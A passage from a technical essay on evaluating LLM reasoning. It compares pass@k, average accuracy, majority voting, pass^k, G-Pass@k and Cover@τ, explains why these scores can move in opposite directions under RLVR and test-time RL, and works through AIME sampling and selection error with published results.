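Yu then considers values of p near 0 and near 1. When p is close to 0, the factor is close to k, which amplifies the gradient of p on the hardest problems. But the algorithm has to estimate that gradient from samples, and if none of them is correct, the estimate is zero and multiplying it by k does not help. When p is close to 1, the factor is close to 0, so training does almost nothing to make the model more reliable. The factor is already small at much lower values of p. For k = 10 and p = 1/2, it is about 0.02, so training nearly stops on a problem the model still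 gets wrong half the time.

Finally, training can reduce the variety of solutions. Suppose a problem has two quite different solutions, and the model uses the first and gives the second a probability below ε. A batch of k samples then contains the second with a probability of at most about kε. If it doesn't turn up, the update favours the first solution, which becomes more dominant. Once the model fails with only a small probability δ, the gap between pass@k and pass@1 is δ − δ^k. This gap approaches zero as δ does, so the extra samples take computing time but add almost no information.

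Yu would therefore keep pass@k for evaluation. A low pass@1 with a high pass@k indicates that a model can produce correct solutions but assigns them low probability.

The result about direction holds for one problem at a time, although Yu's conclusion states it for the expected score as a whole. Changing the relative weights of the problems in a training batch changes the direction of the combined update, which is why Ousherovitch and Tewari's fine-tuned models differed. Ordinary GRPO also has difficulty with unsolved problems, so this doesn't favour either objective. The loss of signal at moderate and high success rates is specific to pass@k, and it should concern anyone who wants a model to be right the first time.

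Chen, Qin and colleagues had published the main evidence on the other side three months earlier. Their method divides a problem's samples into groups of k and rewards every sample in a group if any of them is correct, so wrong attempts grouped with a right one are rewarded too. They average over every possible group so that the rewards don't depend on chance groupings, which makes the mean reward equal to the standard pass@k estimate. By their formulas, with 32 samples per problem and k = 4, the total update is largest for problems that the model solves 25% of the time, compared with 50% in ordinary training.

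They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on puzzles and tested it on the puzzle benchmark Enigmata and on AIME 2025, which was outside the training domain.

| Training | Enigmata average | Enigmata pass@k | AIME 2025 average | AIME 2025 pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 | 10.1 | 4.2 | 15.8 |
| For the average | 12.9 | 21.3 | 5.4 | 19.1 |
| For pass@k | 17.9 | 29.8 | 7.1 | 22.4 |
| For pass@k, then for the average | 30.8 | 40.6 | | |

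Training for pass@k produced a higher average score than training for the average itself. The puzzle results are the stronger evidence for this, because the AIME difference of 1.7 points is only half a problem in 30. On the puzzles, the two-stage recipe scored more than twice as high as ordinary training.

The advantage was much smaller for a 32-billion-parameter model, which averaged 45.2% after ordinary training, 44.5% after pass@k training and 46.8% after both. One category of puzzles, Crypto, may explain much of this difference between the models. The smaller model scored 1.2% on Crypto after ordinary training and 96.9% after the two-stage recipe, while the larger model reached 95.8% with ordinary training alone. I think pass@k training helps a model that ordinary training leaves stuck, and adds little otherwise.

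Chen, Qin and colleagues also say that pass@k training does not harm pass@1, and most but not all of their results support this. On MathVision, a set of math problems with pictures, a vision model's average score fell from 54.6% to 53.9% after pass@k training, then rose to 56.4% after a second stage of ordinary training.

The two papers differ on how to train but largely share the same goal. Chen, Qin and colleagues treat pass@k as a way to raise the average score, and their main result is an average score.

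### The majority, and why it needs no answer key

The voting method is older than RLVR. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) proposed it as "self-consistency" in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. At the time, researchers usually prompted a model with a few worked examples and took the one solution it produced by choosing the most likely token at every step. Wang and colleagues instead sampled 40 solutions, ignored the reasoning, and returned the most common final answer.

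They hypothesized that correct lines of reasoning, even when they differ, agree on the final answer more often than incorrect ones do. There are many possible mistakes, and they tend to lead to different numbers. If so, agreement among the samples is evidence of correctness, and anyone can measure it without knowing the correct answer.

On GSM8K, voting raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model, from 56.5% to 74.4%. It improved all the models they tried, though the weakest, with 20 billion parameters, went only from 4.1% to 7.3%. (The comparison is with the single most likely solution, so these gains are not quite the same as the difference between cons@40 and avg@40.)

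Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model gave the solution, adjusted for length. PaLM scored 74.1%, about the same as with equal votes, because it gave right and wrong solutions almost the same probability. A user therefore could not have used the model's probabilities to decide which sample to trust, but counting the answers did help.

Voting needs final answers that a program can match, so it suits AIME much better than proofs or essays. The user must also pay for every sample. Voting fails whenever a single wrong answer is more common than the correct one.

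The best-known example of a vote after RLVR is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning directly from a pretrained base model. The scores on AIME 2024 differ between versions of *DeepSeek-R1*:

| Version | Average before training | Average after | Vote after | Samples per vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, January 2025 | 15.6% | 71.0% | 86.7% | 64 |
| Later revision | 15.6% | 77.9% | 86.7% | Not stated in the text; 16 in the training plot |

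The majority answer is correct on 26 of the 30 problems in both versions, so the gain from voting is 15.7 or 8.8 points, depending on which average a writer compares it with. A citation that pairs 77.9% with "cons@64" has mixed the two versions.

It would also be a mistake to credit training with a rise from 15.6% to 86.7%, since the first number is an average and the second is a majority-vote score. The effect of training on the majority-vote score is the difference between the base model's score and the trained model's. Comparing one model's average with another's majority-vote score is a mistake too, and critics of xAI's published scores for Grok 3 complained of such a mismatch. In the first version of the paper, DeepSeek-R1-Zero trails OpenAI's o1-0912 by 3.4 points on the average (71.0% vs. 74.4%) but leads it by 3.4 points, or a single problem, on cons@64 (86.7% vs. 83.3%).

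### Replacing the vote with a stated threshold

A plurality vote also depends on the wrong answers, so someone who wants to know how reliable a model is may prefer one of three measures that explicitly set the required share of correct samples.

The strictest is pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. *τ-bench* (2024) introduced it for customer-service agents, which must handle the same request properly every time and not just once in k tries. For a problem with success rate p it equals p^k, and the unbiased estimate from c correct samples out of n is

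C(c,k) / C(n,k).

At k = 1 it is the same as pass@1, and from the same samples it can never exceed the average.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that researchers must compute pass^k for each task before averaging. If a model always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, its pass^2 is 50%, but squaring its overall average would give 25%.

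Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, proposed a more flexible version called G-Pass@k. It is the chance that at least a share τ of k samples are correct. From c correct samples out of n, the estimate for one problem is

Σ C(c,j) · C(n−c,k−j) / C(n,k),

where j runs from τk, rounded up, to k. Each term is the chance that a random group of k contains exactly j correct samples. As τ approaches 0, one correct sample is enough and the result is pass@k. At τ = 1 it is pass^k. For k = 16, requiring nine correct samples gives cons@16 under the strict-majority rule. Liu and colleagues also average the score over all the thresholds above one half, to get a single number for stability.

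They drew 48 samples per problem from a range of models on LiveMathBench, a set of competition and exam problems, and used k = 16. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.6% when half the samples had to be correct and 69.5% when all 16 did. QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, fell from 74.9% to 40.1%. Some decline is unavoidable because a higher threshold makes the test harder. A model that solves a problem 98% of the time would get all 16 samples right only 72% of the time.

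The differences between models are more informative. When both models always took the top-scoring token, Mistral-Large scored 41.6% and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored 51.7%. When all 16 samples had to be correct, Mistral-Large led by 32.9% to 29.0%.

Dragoi and colleagues proposed Cover@τ in October 2025. It is the share of problems whose success rate is at least τ, so it does not depend on k, the number of attempts a user makes. Researchers estimate each success rate from all n samples, and the estimate needs many samples. G-Pass@k approaches Cover@τ as k grows, except for problems whose success rate is exactly at the threshold.

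Dragoi and colleagues compare two imaginary models with the same average. Model A solves every problem half the time. Model B always solves half the problems and never solves the others. With k = 16, the measures give:

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 50% | 50% |
| pass@16 | over 99.9% | 50% |
| G-Pass@16, τ = 0.5 | 59.8% | 50% |
| G-Pass@16, τ = 0.75 | 3.8% | 50% |
| pass^16 | under 0.01% | 50% |
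| Cover@0.2 | 100% | 50% |
| Cover@0.8 | 0% | 50% |

Model B would also score 50% under a plurality vote. Model A could score anywhere from about 50% to nearly 100%, depending on whether its wrong answers agree.

Plotting Cover@τ for every τ from 0 to 1 gives a curve that contains most of the other scores. A problem with success rate p counts towards the curve at every threshold up to p, so the area under the curve is the average. Pass@k is a weighted version of the same area:

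pass@k = ∫ k(1−τ)^(k−1) · Cover@τ dτ, with τ from 0 to 1.

For pass@64, half of the weight falls on thresholds below 1.1%. Replacing (1−τ) with τ in the weight gives pass^k, which depends mostly on thresholds near 1. The strict-majority vote corresponds to the single point τ = 0.5, apart from ties. The plurality vote doesn't correspond to any fixed point on the curve, because its threshold varies from problem to problem.

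So if one model's curve is at least as high as another's everywhere, its average and its pass@k for every k are also at least as high. When the curves cross, the ranking depends on the weights.

### How Cover@τ reorders the training methods

Dragoi and colleagues wanted a measure that lucky guesses could not inflate. In a set of probability problems from the OMEGA benchmark, the test answers take only 30 different values, and their base model solved every problem at least once in 8,192 samples. On a harder version of the test, the base model's pass@k was well above that of the trained models at large k. It had a similar lead in Cover@τ at thresholds below 1%, but its coverage was much lower at a threshold of 2.5%.

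They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with five methods on two kinds of algebra exercise and tested the resulting models on integration problems from Reasoning Gym, which generates problems with code.

| Method | Average | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 49.7 | 55.7 | 39.7 |
| GRPO | 59.7 | 66.0 | 48.7 |
| KL-Cov | 58.6 | 62.0 | 56.3 |
| PPO | 57.9 | 60.0 | 55.7 |
| GSPO | 56.1 | 57.7 | 48.0 |
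| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely solutions | 44.0 | 51.7 | 34.0 |

GRPO comes first on the average and on Cover@0.2, but third on Cover@0.8, where it trails KL-Cov by 7.7 points. KL-Cov penalizes changes to the tokens that contribute most to a model's loss of variety. Its lead over GRPO at the high threshold is somewhat surprising, because such a method might be expected to do best at low thresholds, where variety helps. I would not rank the two methods by GRPO's 1.1-point lead on the average, which is small. The gap at 0.8 is harder to dismiss, although the table gives no margins of error for either gap.

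The last row gives results for the method that He and colleagues used to improve pass@k at large k on Lean proofs. Here it scored below the untrained model on all three metrics. This is only one task, but it shows that a method that helps with rare successes in one setting may not give dependable answers in another.

On five OMEGA tasks, KL-Cov ranked first on every score, but the order of the other five models varied with the score used. GSPO, a variant of GRPO, ranked fifth at a threshold of 0.2 and second at 0.8. Both thresholds are arbitrary, so the whole curve is a safer guide than either point.

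### Total accuracy or reliability on each problem

Two models can both average 90% on ten problems if one solves each problem 90% of the time and the other always solves nine and always fails the tenth.

| Measure | 90% on every problem | Perfect on nine, never on the tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 90% | 90% |
| Strict-majority vote of 8 | 99.5% | 90% |
| pass^8 | 43% | 90% |

Supporters of the average regard these models as equally good, because someone who asks each question once gets one wrong answer in ten from either, whether the errors are scattered or concentrated. Supporters of the vote and of the thresholds think the distribution of errors matters, but they can disagree about which model is better. Voting corrects scattered errors but can't help with a problem the model always gets wrong. If each run is used on its own, scattered errors are worse, because the user can't count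 on the first model for any problem.

The demand for near-perfect reliability is most convincing for agents that act on a user's behalf, because if an agent sends the wrong email on one run in three, a later success does not undo the harm. In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models three times on each of a large set of such tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest average score, while Claude Opus 4.6 most often passed all three runs. When the researchers made some of the tools fail at random, pass@3 stayed fairly stable but pass^3 fell by as much as 24 points.

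A wrong answer to a practice AIME problem does no comparable harm, and the user can run the model several times and take the most common answer. The case for a threshold near 100% is therefore weaker for math benchmarks, and the choice between the average answer and the majority answer depends largely on whether users will pay for more than one sample.

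## Why average accuracy and majority accuracy can move in opposite directions

Avg@k rises with every extra correct sample, while cons@k changes only when the correct answer becomes, or stops being, the most common one. Suppose that on each of two problems, all of a model's wrong samples give the same answer. If training raises the success rate on the first problem from 10% to 40%, the average on that problem rises by 30 points, but the wrong answer is still the most common. If training also lowers the success rate on the second problem from 55% to 45%, the average there falls by only 10 points, but the wrong answer becomes the most common. Across the two problems, the average rises and the majority score falls.

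### Two problems and 63 votes

Take a benchmark of two problems, each with a single wrong answer, and a vote of 63 samples. An odd number rules out ties, so the correct answer needs at least 32 votes. (Adding a 64th sample and breaking ties at random would leave the expected score exactly the same.) The chance that the correct answer wins is

P(win) = Σ C(63,j) · p^j · (1−p)^(63−j), with j from 32 to 63.

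The probability that the majority vote is correct is 5.4% at a success rate of 0.40, 21.2% at 0.45, 78.8% at 0.55 and 94.6% at 0.60. It is practically 0% at 0.10 and practically 100% at 0.95.

| | Success rates | Average | cons@63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A before training | 0.55 and 0.10 | 32.5% | 39.4% |
| Model A after training | 0.45 and 0.40 | 42.5% | 13.3% |
| Model B before training | 0.95 and 0.45 | 70.0% | 60.6% |
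| Model B after training | 0.60 and 0.60 | 60.0% | 94.6% |

Model A's average rises by 10 points while its majority score falls by 26. Most of the improvement is on the second problem, where the correct answer is still not the most common one. If further training raised that problem from 0.40 to 0.60, cons@63 would rise to 57.9%, so a drop in the majority score can be temporary.

Model B's average accuracy falls while its majority accuracy rises. It loses 35 points on a problem it almost always solved, but a success rate of 0.60 is still enough to win most votes. Its gain of only 15 points on the other problem is enough to make the correct answer the most common one. This training makes the model worse for someone who runs it once per question, but much better for someone who always takes a majority vote over 63 samples.

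Pass@63 is above 99.9% in all four rows, so it would not reveal either change.

### How the score changes as the vote gets longer

Liu (2026), in *When Can Voting Help, Hurt, or Change Course?*, works out exactly how a vote's accuracy depends on its length when every problem has just two possible answers. Suppose 2n+1 samples have voted and two more arrive. The new samples can change the result only if the margin was a single vote. If the correct answer was one vote behind, it wins when both new samples are correct. If it was one vote ahead, it loses when both are wrong. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives the change in the chance of winning:

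C(2n+1, n+1) · [p(1−p)]^(n+1) · (2p−1).

The last factor is positive when p is above one half and negative when p is below, so extra votes on any one problem either always help or always hurt. The middle factor is largest at p = 1/2 and shrinks faster with n the further p is from there. Majority accuracy on a problem therefore levels off after a few votes when p is far from one half, but keeps changing over many more votes when p is close to it. Going from one vote to three adds 9.6 points on a problem with p = 0.8 and 2.5 points on one with p = 0.55. Going from 21 votes to 23 adds 0.04 points on the first and 0.75 on the second.

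This is why a benchmark score can rise and then fall as the vote gets longer, even though no single problem does. One of Liu's examples is a population in which 60% of problems have a success rate of 0.8 and 40% have a success rate of 0.3. Its accuracy at different vote lengths is:

| Votes | Problems at 0.8 | Problems at 0.3 | Whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 30.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 21.6% | 62.4% |
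| 5 | 94.2% | 16.3% | 63.0% |
| 7 | 96.7% | 12.6% | 63.0% |
| 11 | 98.8% | 7.8% | 62.4% |
| 21 | 99.9% | 2.6% | 61.0% |
| 63 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 60.0% |

Majority voting quickly raises accuracy on the easier problems until there is no room for improvement. The harder problems have a single-answer accuracy closer to one half (0.2 away, compared with 0.3), so their losses continue over more votes. From five votes to seven, the losses are already very slightly larger than the gains, and by 63 votes they have cancelled the whole benefit of voting.

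Liu describes the balance with a "signed voting signature", which pairs each success rate above one half with the one equally far below, such as 0.7 with 0.3. Equal numbers of problems at 0.7 and 0.3 cancel out, because together they average 50% accuracy at every vote length. The signature records what remains after these pairs cancel, weighting each problem by 2p−1, where p is its success rate. In the mixture above, the problems at 0.8 contribute 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and those at 0.3 contribute 0.4 × (−0.4) = −0.16. Liu proves that the signature determines the accuracy at every vote length and can be recovered from the full curve of those accuracies. Two models that differ only in pairs that cancel therefore have the same two-answer voting accuracy at every vote length.

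The average says little about the shape of this curve. Liu constructs five populations that all have an average of 75%:

| Success rates | As the vote gets longer | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| 3/4 of problems at 1, 1/4 at 0 | Constant | 75% |
| 2/3 at 1, 1/3 at 0.25 | Falls quickly | 66.7% |
| 70% at 0.9, 30% at 0.4 | Rises, then falls | 70% |
| 7/12 at 1, 5/24 at 0.6, 5/24 at 0.2 | Falls, then rises | 79.2% |
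| 24/49 at 1, 25/49 at 0.51 | Rises very slowly | 100% |

The limit is the share of problems with a success rate above one half (a problem at exactly one half counts as half). The last population would need thousands of votes per problem to approach this limit, because a problem with a success rate of 0.51 needs nearly 7,000 votes to have a 95% chance of a correct majority.

In *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024), Chen, Davis and colleagues had already found that GPT-3.5's voting accuracy on physics questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, rose and then fell as they added calls to the model. They attributed this to a mixture of easy questions, on which more votes help, and hard ones, on which more votes hurt. They also gave the formula for adding two votes and showed how to estimate the best number of calls from a small set of questions. Liu adds the complete classification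 of possible curves and of the populations that produce them.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) makes the same point in terms of errors. A vote can fail because the model's most likely answer is wrong, or because the sampled votes happened to favour a different answer. More votes reduce only the second kind of failure. When the most likely answer is wrong, random variation helps, because a vote over a few samples will sometimes pick the correct answer, while a vote over many almost never will.

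*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) finds that for small models, a vote over 64 samples does worse than a single sample on most hard science questions. Neither the level of agreement among a few samples nor the model's token-level uncertainty predicted which questions these were. However, a vote that lowers accuracy on most questions can still raise the benchmark score. If 60% of questions have a success rate of 0.1 and 40% have a success rate of 0.8, a vote over many samples lowers accuracy by 10 points on each question in the first group and raises it by 20 points on each in the second, so the score rises from 38% to 40%.

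### When a problem has several wrong answers

The two-answer theory leaves out the many different wrong answers a model can give to the same AIME question. With several wrong answers, average accuracy and the majority result can move in opposite directions on a single problem.

Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a problem with probability 0.30 and three wrong answers with probabilities 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20. The correct answer is the most likely, so it wins a vote over enough samples. Its lead is small, but with 1,000 samples it wins about 97% of the time. Now suppose training raises the correct answer's probability to 0.40 and moves the rest onto one wrong answer, which then has 0.60. Average accuracy on this problem rises by 10 points, but the correct answer now loses a vote over many samples almost every time. The reverse change would lower average accuracy but let the correct answer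 win the vote, because the wrong samples would be split among several answers.

Liu shows that the distribution of wrong answers matters even with three votes. At a success rate of 0.40, the vote is right 35.2% of the time if every wrong sample gives the same answer, which is worse than a single sample. If the wrong samples split evenly between two answers, the vote is right 42.4% of the time. The difference comes entirely from three-way disagreements, which occur 21.6% of the time in the split case and which a random tie-break resolves correctly a third of the time. With more samples, the vote's accuracy approaches zero in the first case and 100% in the second. This holds for any success rate between one third and one half.

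If K−1 wrong answers are all equally likely, the correct answer wins a long vote whenever its success rate is above 1/K.

Submitting more than one answer does not necessarily help. Di, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-Majority*, consider a user who submits the k most common answers and succeeds if any is correct. They prove that for any fixed k, this keeps failing on some problems however many samples the user draws, because at least k wrong answers are each more likely than the correct one.

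### Do a model's wrong answers become more alike?

For errors to explain a falling majority score, the wrong answers must concentrate as the average rises. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measures this concentration with a collision index, the chance that two wrong samples for the same problem give the same answer. If n samples are wrong and n_a of them give answer a, the index is

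Σ n_a(n_a−1) / [n(n−1)],

summed over the wrong answers. In the earlier four-problem example, the index is 0.1 for problem 2, where only two of the five wrong samples agreed, and 1 for problem 3, where all five did.

Althoubi used two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning. Because the same weights produce both kinds of answer, differences in training data or model size cannot explain the results. Each model answered every problem eight times in each mode.

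| Benchmark and model size | Collision index, reasoning on | Reasoning off | Distinct answers, on | Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, 8B | 0.509 | 0.379 | 339 | 522 |
| MATH-500, 32B | 0.487 | 0.297 | 334 | 542 |
| AIME, 8B | 0.263 | 0.141 | 143 | 292 |
| AIME, 32B | 0.193 | 0.096 | 152 | 324 |
| AMC, 8B | 0.253 | 0.218 | 67 | 106 |
| AMC, 32B | 0.594 | 0.163 | 52 | 122 |

Wrong answers matched each other more often when reasoning was on, both in all six rows and in four comparisons on multiple-choice benchmarks. Part of this could be selection, since a model gets fewer problems wrong when it reasons, and the ones it still gets wrong may be those with a tempting mistake. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems with at least two wrong answers in each mode, reasoning on and reasoning off. The median difference fell only slightly, from 0.133 to 0.124, and the difference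 had the same sign in all nine comparisons with enough problems.

This did not make voting less useful overall. Reasoning also cut the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were correct from 36.9% to 13.6% on average, which left far fewer problems where the spread of wrong answers could decide the vote. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples instead of using one corrected about a quarter of the remaining errors, with or without reasoning. The majority score falls only when the harm from concentrated errors exceeds the benefit of making fewer errors, and here the two effects roughly cancelled.

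Switching reasoning on is not the same as training with RLVR. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) compares models before and after RLVR, and measures the entropy of their final answers, which is low when a few answers account for most of the samples. In every comparison, avg@32 rose and answer entropy fell. For DAPO-32B the average went from 43.0% to 61.3% and the entropy from 1.61 to 0.61. But this measure covers all answers, including the correct one, so it can fall simply because the model is right more often. It does not show that the remaining wrong answers have become more alike. (It does show that the variety of a model's wording is a poor guide to the variety of its answers, because two of the trained models became less certain about individual tokens even as their final answers became more concentrated.)

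A more direct measure comes from *Geometric Self-Distillation for Reasoning Generalization* (2026), which studies training methods where a model learns from a version of itself. It draws 16 solutions to each problem and counts a "false consensus" when at least 75% agree on a wrong answer. It reports how common this is among problems with a wrong majority, so that a method doesn't look better just for being more accurate. The rate was highest for the FwdKL method and lowest for the paper's own method, GEOSD. Among problems where over 60% of samples agreed, stronger agreement went with higher accuracy after GEOSD training (rising from 60% to 89%) but with lower accuracy after FwdKL training (falling from 53% to 43%). Neither method is RLVR, but the result shows that the training method can affect whether agreement is still a sign of correctness.

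### Runs that report both scores

Few published reinforcement-learning runs show average and majority scores moving in opposite directions. Many papers report only one of the two, and when they report both, the scores usually rise together.

The clearest examples are in the appendix of *Diversity or Precision?*, a study by Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) of how pretraining affects later reinforcement learning. They trained several versions of a 4-billion-parameter model with GRPO, rewarding correct answers, and scored each one every 100 steps with 128 samples per problem. In four of these runs, each scored on six benchmarks, average accuracy rose between step 100 and step 1,000 in all 24 cases. Majority accuracy rose in 22, stayed the same in one and fell in one.

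The case where it fell was Minerva. Picking other checkpoints or another benchmark turns up more reversals:

| Benchmark and training steps | Average | cons@128 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minerva, 100 to 1,000 | 8.50 → 12.10 | 16.91 → 16.18 | 42.52 → 43.45 |
| Minerva, 400 to 900 | 11.34 → 12.23 | 18.01 → 15.44 | 43.82 → 46.06 |
| MATH-500, 500 to 900 | 50.59 → 53.09 | 63.20 → 61.80 | 88.89 → 89.21 |
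| Mean of six benchmarks, 500 to 1,000 | 19.51 → 21.37 | 28.58 → 27.87 | 50.21 → 50.09 |

The MATH-500 row comes from a different run than the other rows. The first Minerva row shows a loss of two problems out of 272, which could easily be chance. The second Minerva row shows a loss of seven out of 272, and the MATH-500 row a loss of seven out of 500. These losses are larger, but with so many checkpoints to choose from, we would expect some pairs to show losses this large by chance.

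The last row is also misleading because the mean gives each benchmark equal weight, so one of AIME's 30 problems counts as much as 22 of OlympiadBench's 675. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the model's majority vote was right on one fewer problem on AIME 2024, one fewer on AMC and five fewer on Minerva, but on 11 more on OlympiadBench and nine more on MATH-500. The mean majority score fell even though the vote was right on 13 more problems in total.

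The Minerva scores look like Model A's, with a low average that improves mostly on problems where the majority answer is still wrong. Concentrated errors would produce the same pattern. We would need the individual answers to tell the two explanations apart, because the average and majority scores are consistent with both.

### Models trained on their own votes

Average accuracy and majority accuracy should be most likely to move in opposite directions when the majority vote determines the reward. In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the model answers each problem many times, and the training algorithm rewards the answers that agree with the majority. This requires no answer key, so researchers can train the model on the test problems themselves.

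Training a model on its own majority vote makes the leading answer to a problem more common, whether or not it is correct. If every problem changed independently in this way, every sample would eventually give its problem's leading answer. Average accuracy would then converge to the initial accuracy of a majority vote over many samples, while that majority-vote accuracy would not change. Model A, which starts with correct-answer rates of 0.55 and 0.10 on two problems, would rise from an average of 32.5% to 50%. Model B, which starts at 0.95 and 0.45, would fall from 70% to 50% because the vote it learns from is less accurate than its average.

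*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about methods that reward a model for agreeing with itself or for being confident. These methods all sharpen the model's initial preferences, which helps when those preferences are mostly right. In the paper's experiments, performance consistently rose and then fell, and the model's initial preferences determined when the decline began.

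In practice, problems do not change independently. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, note that TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's cons@64 on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%, which could not happen if training only reinforced each problem's leading answer. They attribute this gain to the fact that every problem in a training batch updates the same parameters. In a typical batch, a problem's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong majority therefore does little damage by itself, and errors from different problems mostly cancel because they do not push the model in a common direction.

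To test this, they flipped some of the correct rewards. Flipping up to 30% at random preserved the expected direction of the update, but flipping 20% using a rule based on solution length did not, because those errors all pushed the update the same way.

Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same problems, once with rewards for agreeing with the majority and once with rewards for correct answers. They then tested both models on MATH-500, which was not part of the training. After 20 steps the gains over the base model, in percentage points, were:

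| Reward | Single-sample accuracy | cons@64 |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the majority | +23.7 | +2.6 |
| Correct answers | +26.2 | +9.9 |

Training on votes was almost as good as training on correct answers when judged by single answers, but it achieved only about a quarter of the gain when judged by the majority answer. The two scores did not move in opposite directions, but most of the difference between the rewards appeared only in majority accuracy.

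The base model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500. Training on votes corrected 13 of these, about three times as many as would change from drawing new samples alone. Only 4.4% of the majorities that had been correct became wrong. None of these problems was used in training, so the corrections must have come from what the model learned from other problems.

The training data still showed a problem in the run trained on votes, where samples increasingly agreed on wrong answers. At the start, the share of samples that agreed with the majority was 9 points higher than the share that were correct. By the end, this gap had grown to 15 points in that run but stayed at 9 to 10 points in the other.

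*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) found much more damage when it followed individual problems through TTRL. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it classified 53.8% of MATH-500 problems as degraded and only 0.2% as learned. The degraded share was 13.8% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 0.8% for Qwen3-4B, which already solved most of the problems reliably.

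The average did not reveal this. Lin and colleagues describe the Llama model's average as stable or slightly better, and in their main results it rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. Gains on the remaining problems must have outweighed the losses.

They also tracked how often the correct answer won the vote on problems that ended up degraded or always wrong. For the Llama model on MATH-500, this rate fell from about 58% early in training to nearly zero in the final third. The fall is partly due to selection, because they chose problems that had ended badly. Still, the correct answer won the vote on many of these problems early on, and it rarely regained the majority once a wrong answer had taken over. This is the closest published evidence to a case where average accuracy rises while majority accuracy falls, although it covers only the selected problems, not the whole benchmark.

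Differences between the two studies may explain the contrast. Wilson and colleagues trained for only 20 steps and tested on other problems, while Lin and colleagues trained repeatedly on the test problems. Wilson and colleagues predict that votes will fail as rewards when a model keeps revisiting the same problems, because its errors have time to accumulate. Lin and colleagues' results for Qwen3-4B show that the model matters too. But He, Zuo and colleagues found that small datasets protected models from collapse, so repetition is probably not the whole explanation.

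Training longer on majority-vote rewards can lower majority accuracy, even when the training questions are separate from the test questions. *Co-rewarding* (2025) trained three Qwen models on MATH with these rewards and found that their majority accuracy peaked early and then dropped sharply, especially on harder questions. Its own method also has the model vote on a reworded version of each question, so a wrong answer that depends on the wording is less likely to win both votes. Models trained this way avoided the drop.

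*Wisdom of the Crowd* (2025) studied votes among several models rather than repeated samples from one. Most methods that trained each model on its own feedback failed to improve the group's majority accuracy or made it worse. Training the models on their collective vote raised majority accuracy from 48.7% to 50.9%.

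## How much of a difference small samples can show

Each problem on a 30-problem AIME is worth 3.3 points, so many published gains amount to only one or two problems. Two kinds of error can produce a gap that large between equally good models. Sampling error comes from drawing only a few solutions to each problem, which leaves its success rate uncertain. Selection error comes from having only 30 problems, which may suit one model better than the other. Drawing more samples reduces sampling error but not selection error.

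*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these prediction noise and data noise, and notes that someone who cares only about one specific set of questions can ignore data noise. Most people who read an AIME score want to know how good the model is at competition mathematics, so they have to allow for both.

### Sampling error and selection error on AIME

A single sample on a problem with success rate p scores 1 or 0, with variance p(1−p), and averaging k independent samples divides that variance by k. Since avg@k is the mean over N problems, its standard error (the typical size of its random error) is

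SE = √(Σ p(1−p) / k) / N,

where the sum runs over the problems. With 30 problems that all have p = 0.7, this is 8.4 points for one sample per problem and about 1 point for 64.

For a given average, sampling error is largest when every problem has the same success rate. A model that always solves 21 of 30 problems and never solves the other nine averages 70% with no sampling error. Real models are somewhere in between. In *Evaluation is All You Need*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, 64 times on AIME 2024 with one sample per problem each time. The lowest score was 60.0% and the highest 83.3%, a difference of seven problems. From the tenth run onwards, the running average stayed between 70.3% and 72.2%, and it ended at 71.8%. The standard deviation of a single run works out at 5.3 points, compared with 8.2 if every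 problem had the same success rate.

The same runs give a rough estimate of the selection error. For one sample on a randomly chosen problem, the total variance depends only on the average success rate p̄, and it splits into two parts:

p̄(1−p̄) = mean of p(1−p) + variance of p between problems.

For this model, the total variance of 0.203 is the sum of 0.086 from sampling within each problem and 0.117 from differences between problems. The selection error of a 30-problem average is therefore √(0.117/30), or 6.2 points, however many samples the researcher draws per problem.

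| Samples per problem | Sampling error | Sampling and selection error combined | Gap between two such models that a test on these 30 problems would detect four times in five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 8.2 | 21 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 6.5 | 7.5 |
| 64 | 0.7 | 6.3 | 2.6 |
| 256 | 0.3 | 6.2 | 1.3 |

Going from one sample to 64 divides the sampling error by eight, but the combined error falls only from 8.2 points to 6.3. Zhu and colleagues' results show how much the choice of problems can matter, since the same model averaged 56.6% on AIME 2025, 15 points lower than on AIME 2024.

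Researchers can easily miss the selection error if they treat 64 samples on each of 30 problems as 1,920 separate questions. For this model, that calculation gives a standard error of 1.0 point, about a sixth of the combined error. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations, notes that standard errors can be more than three times the naive ones when they account for repeated samples of the same question.

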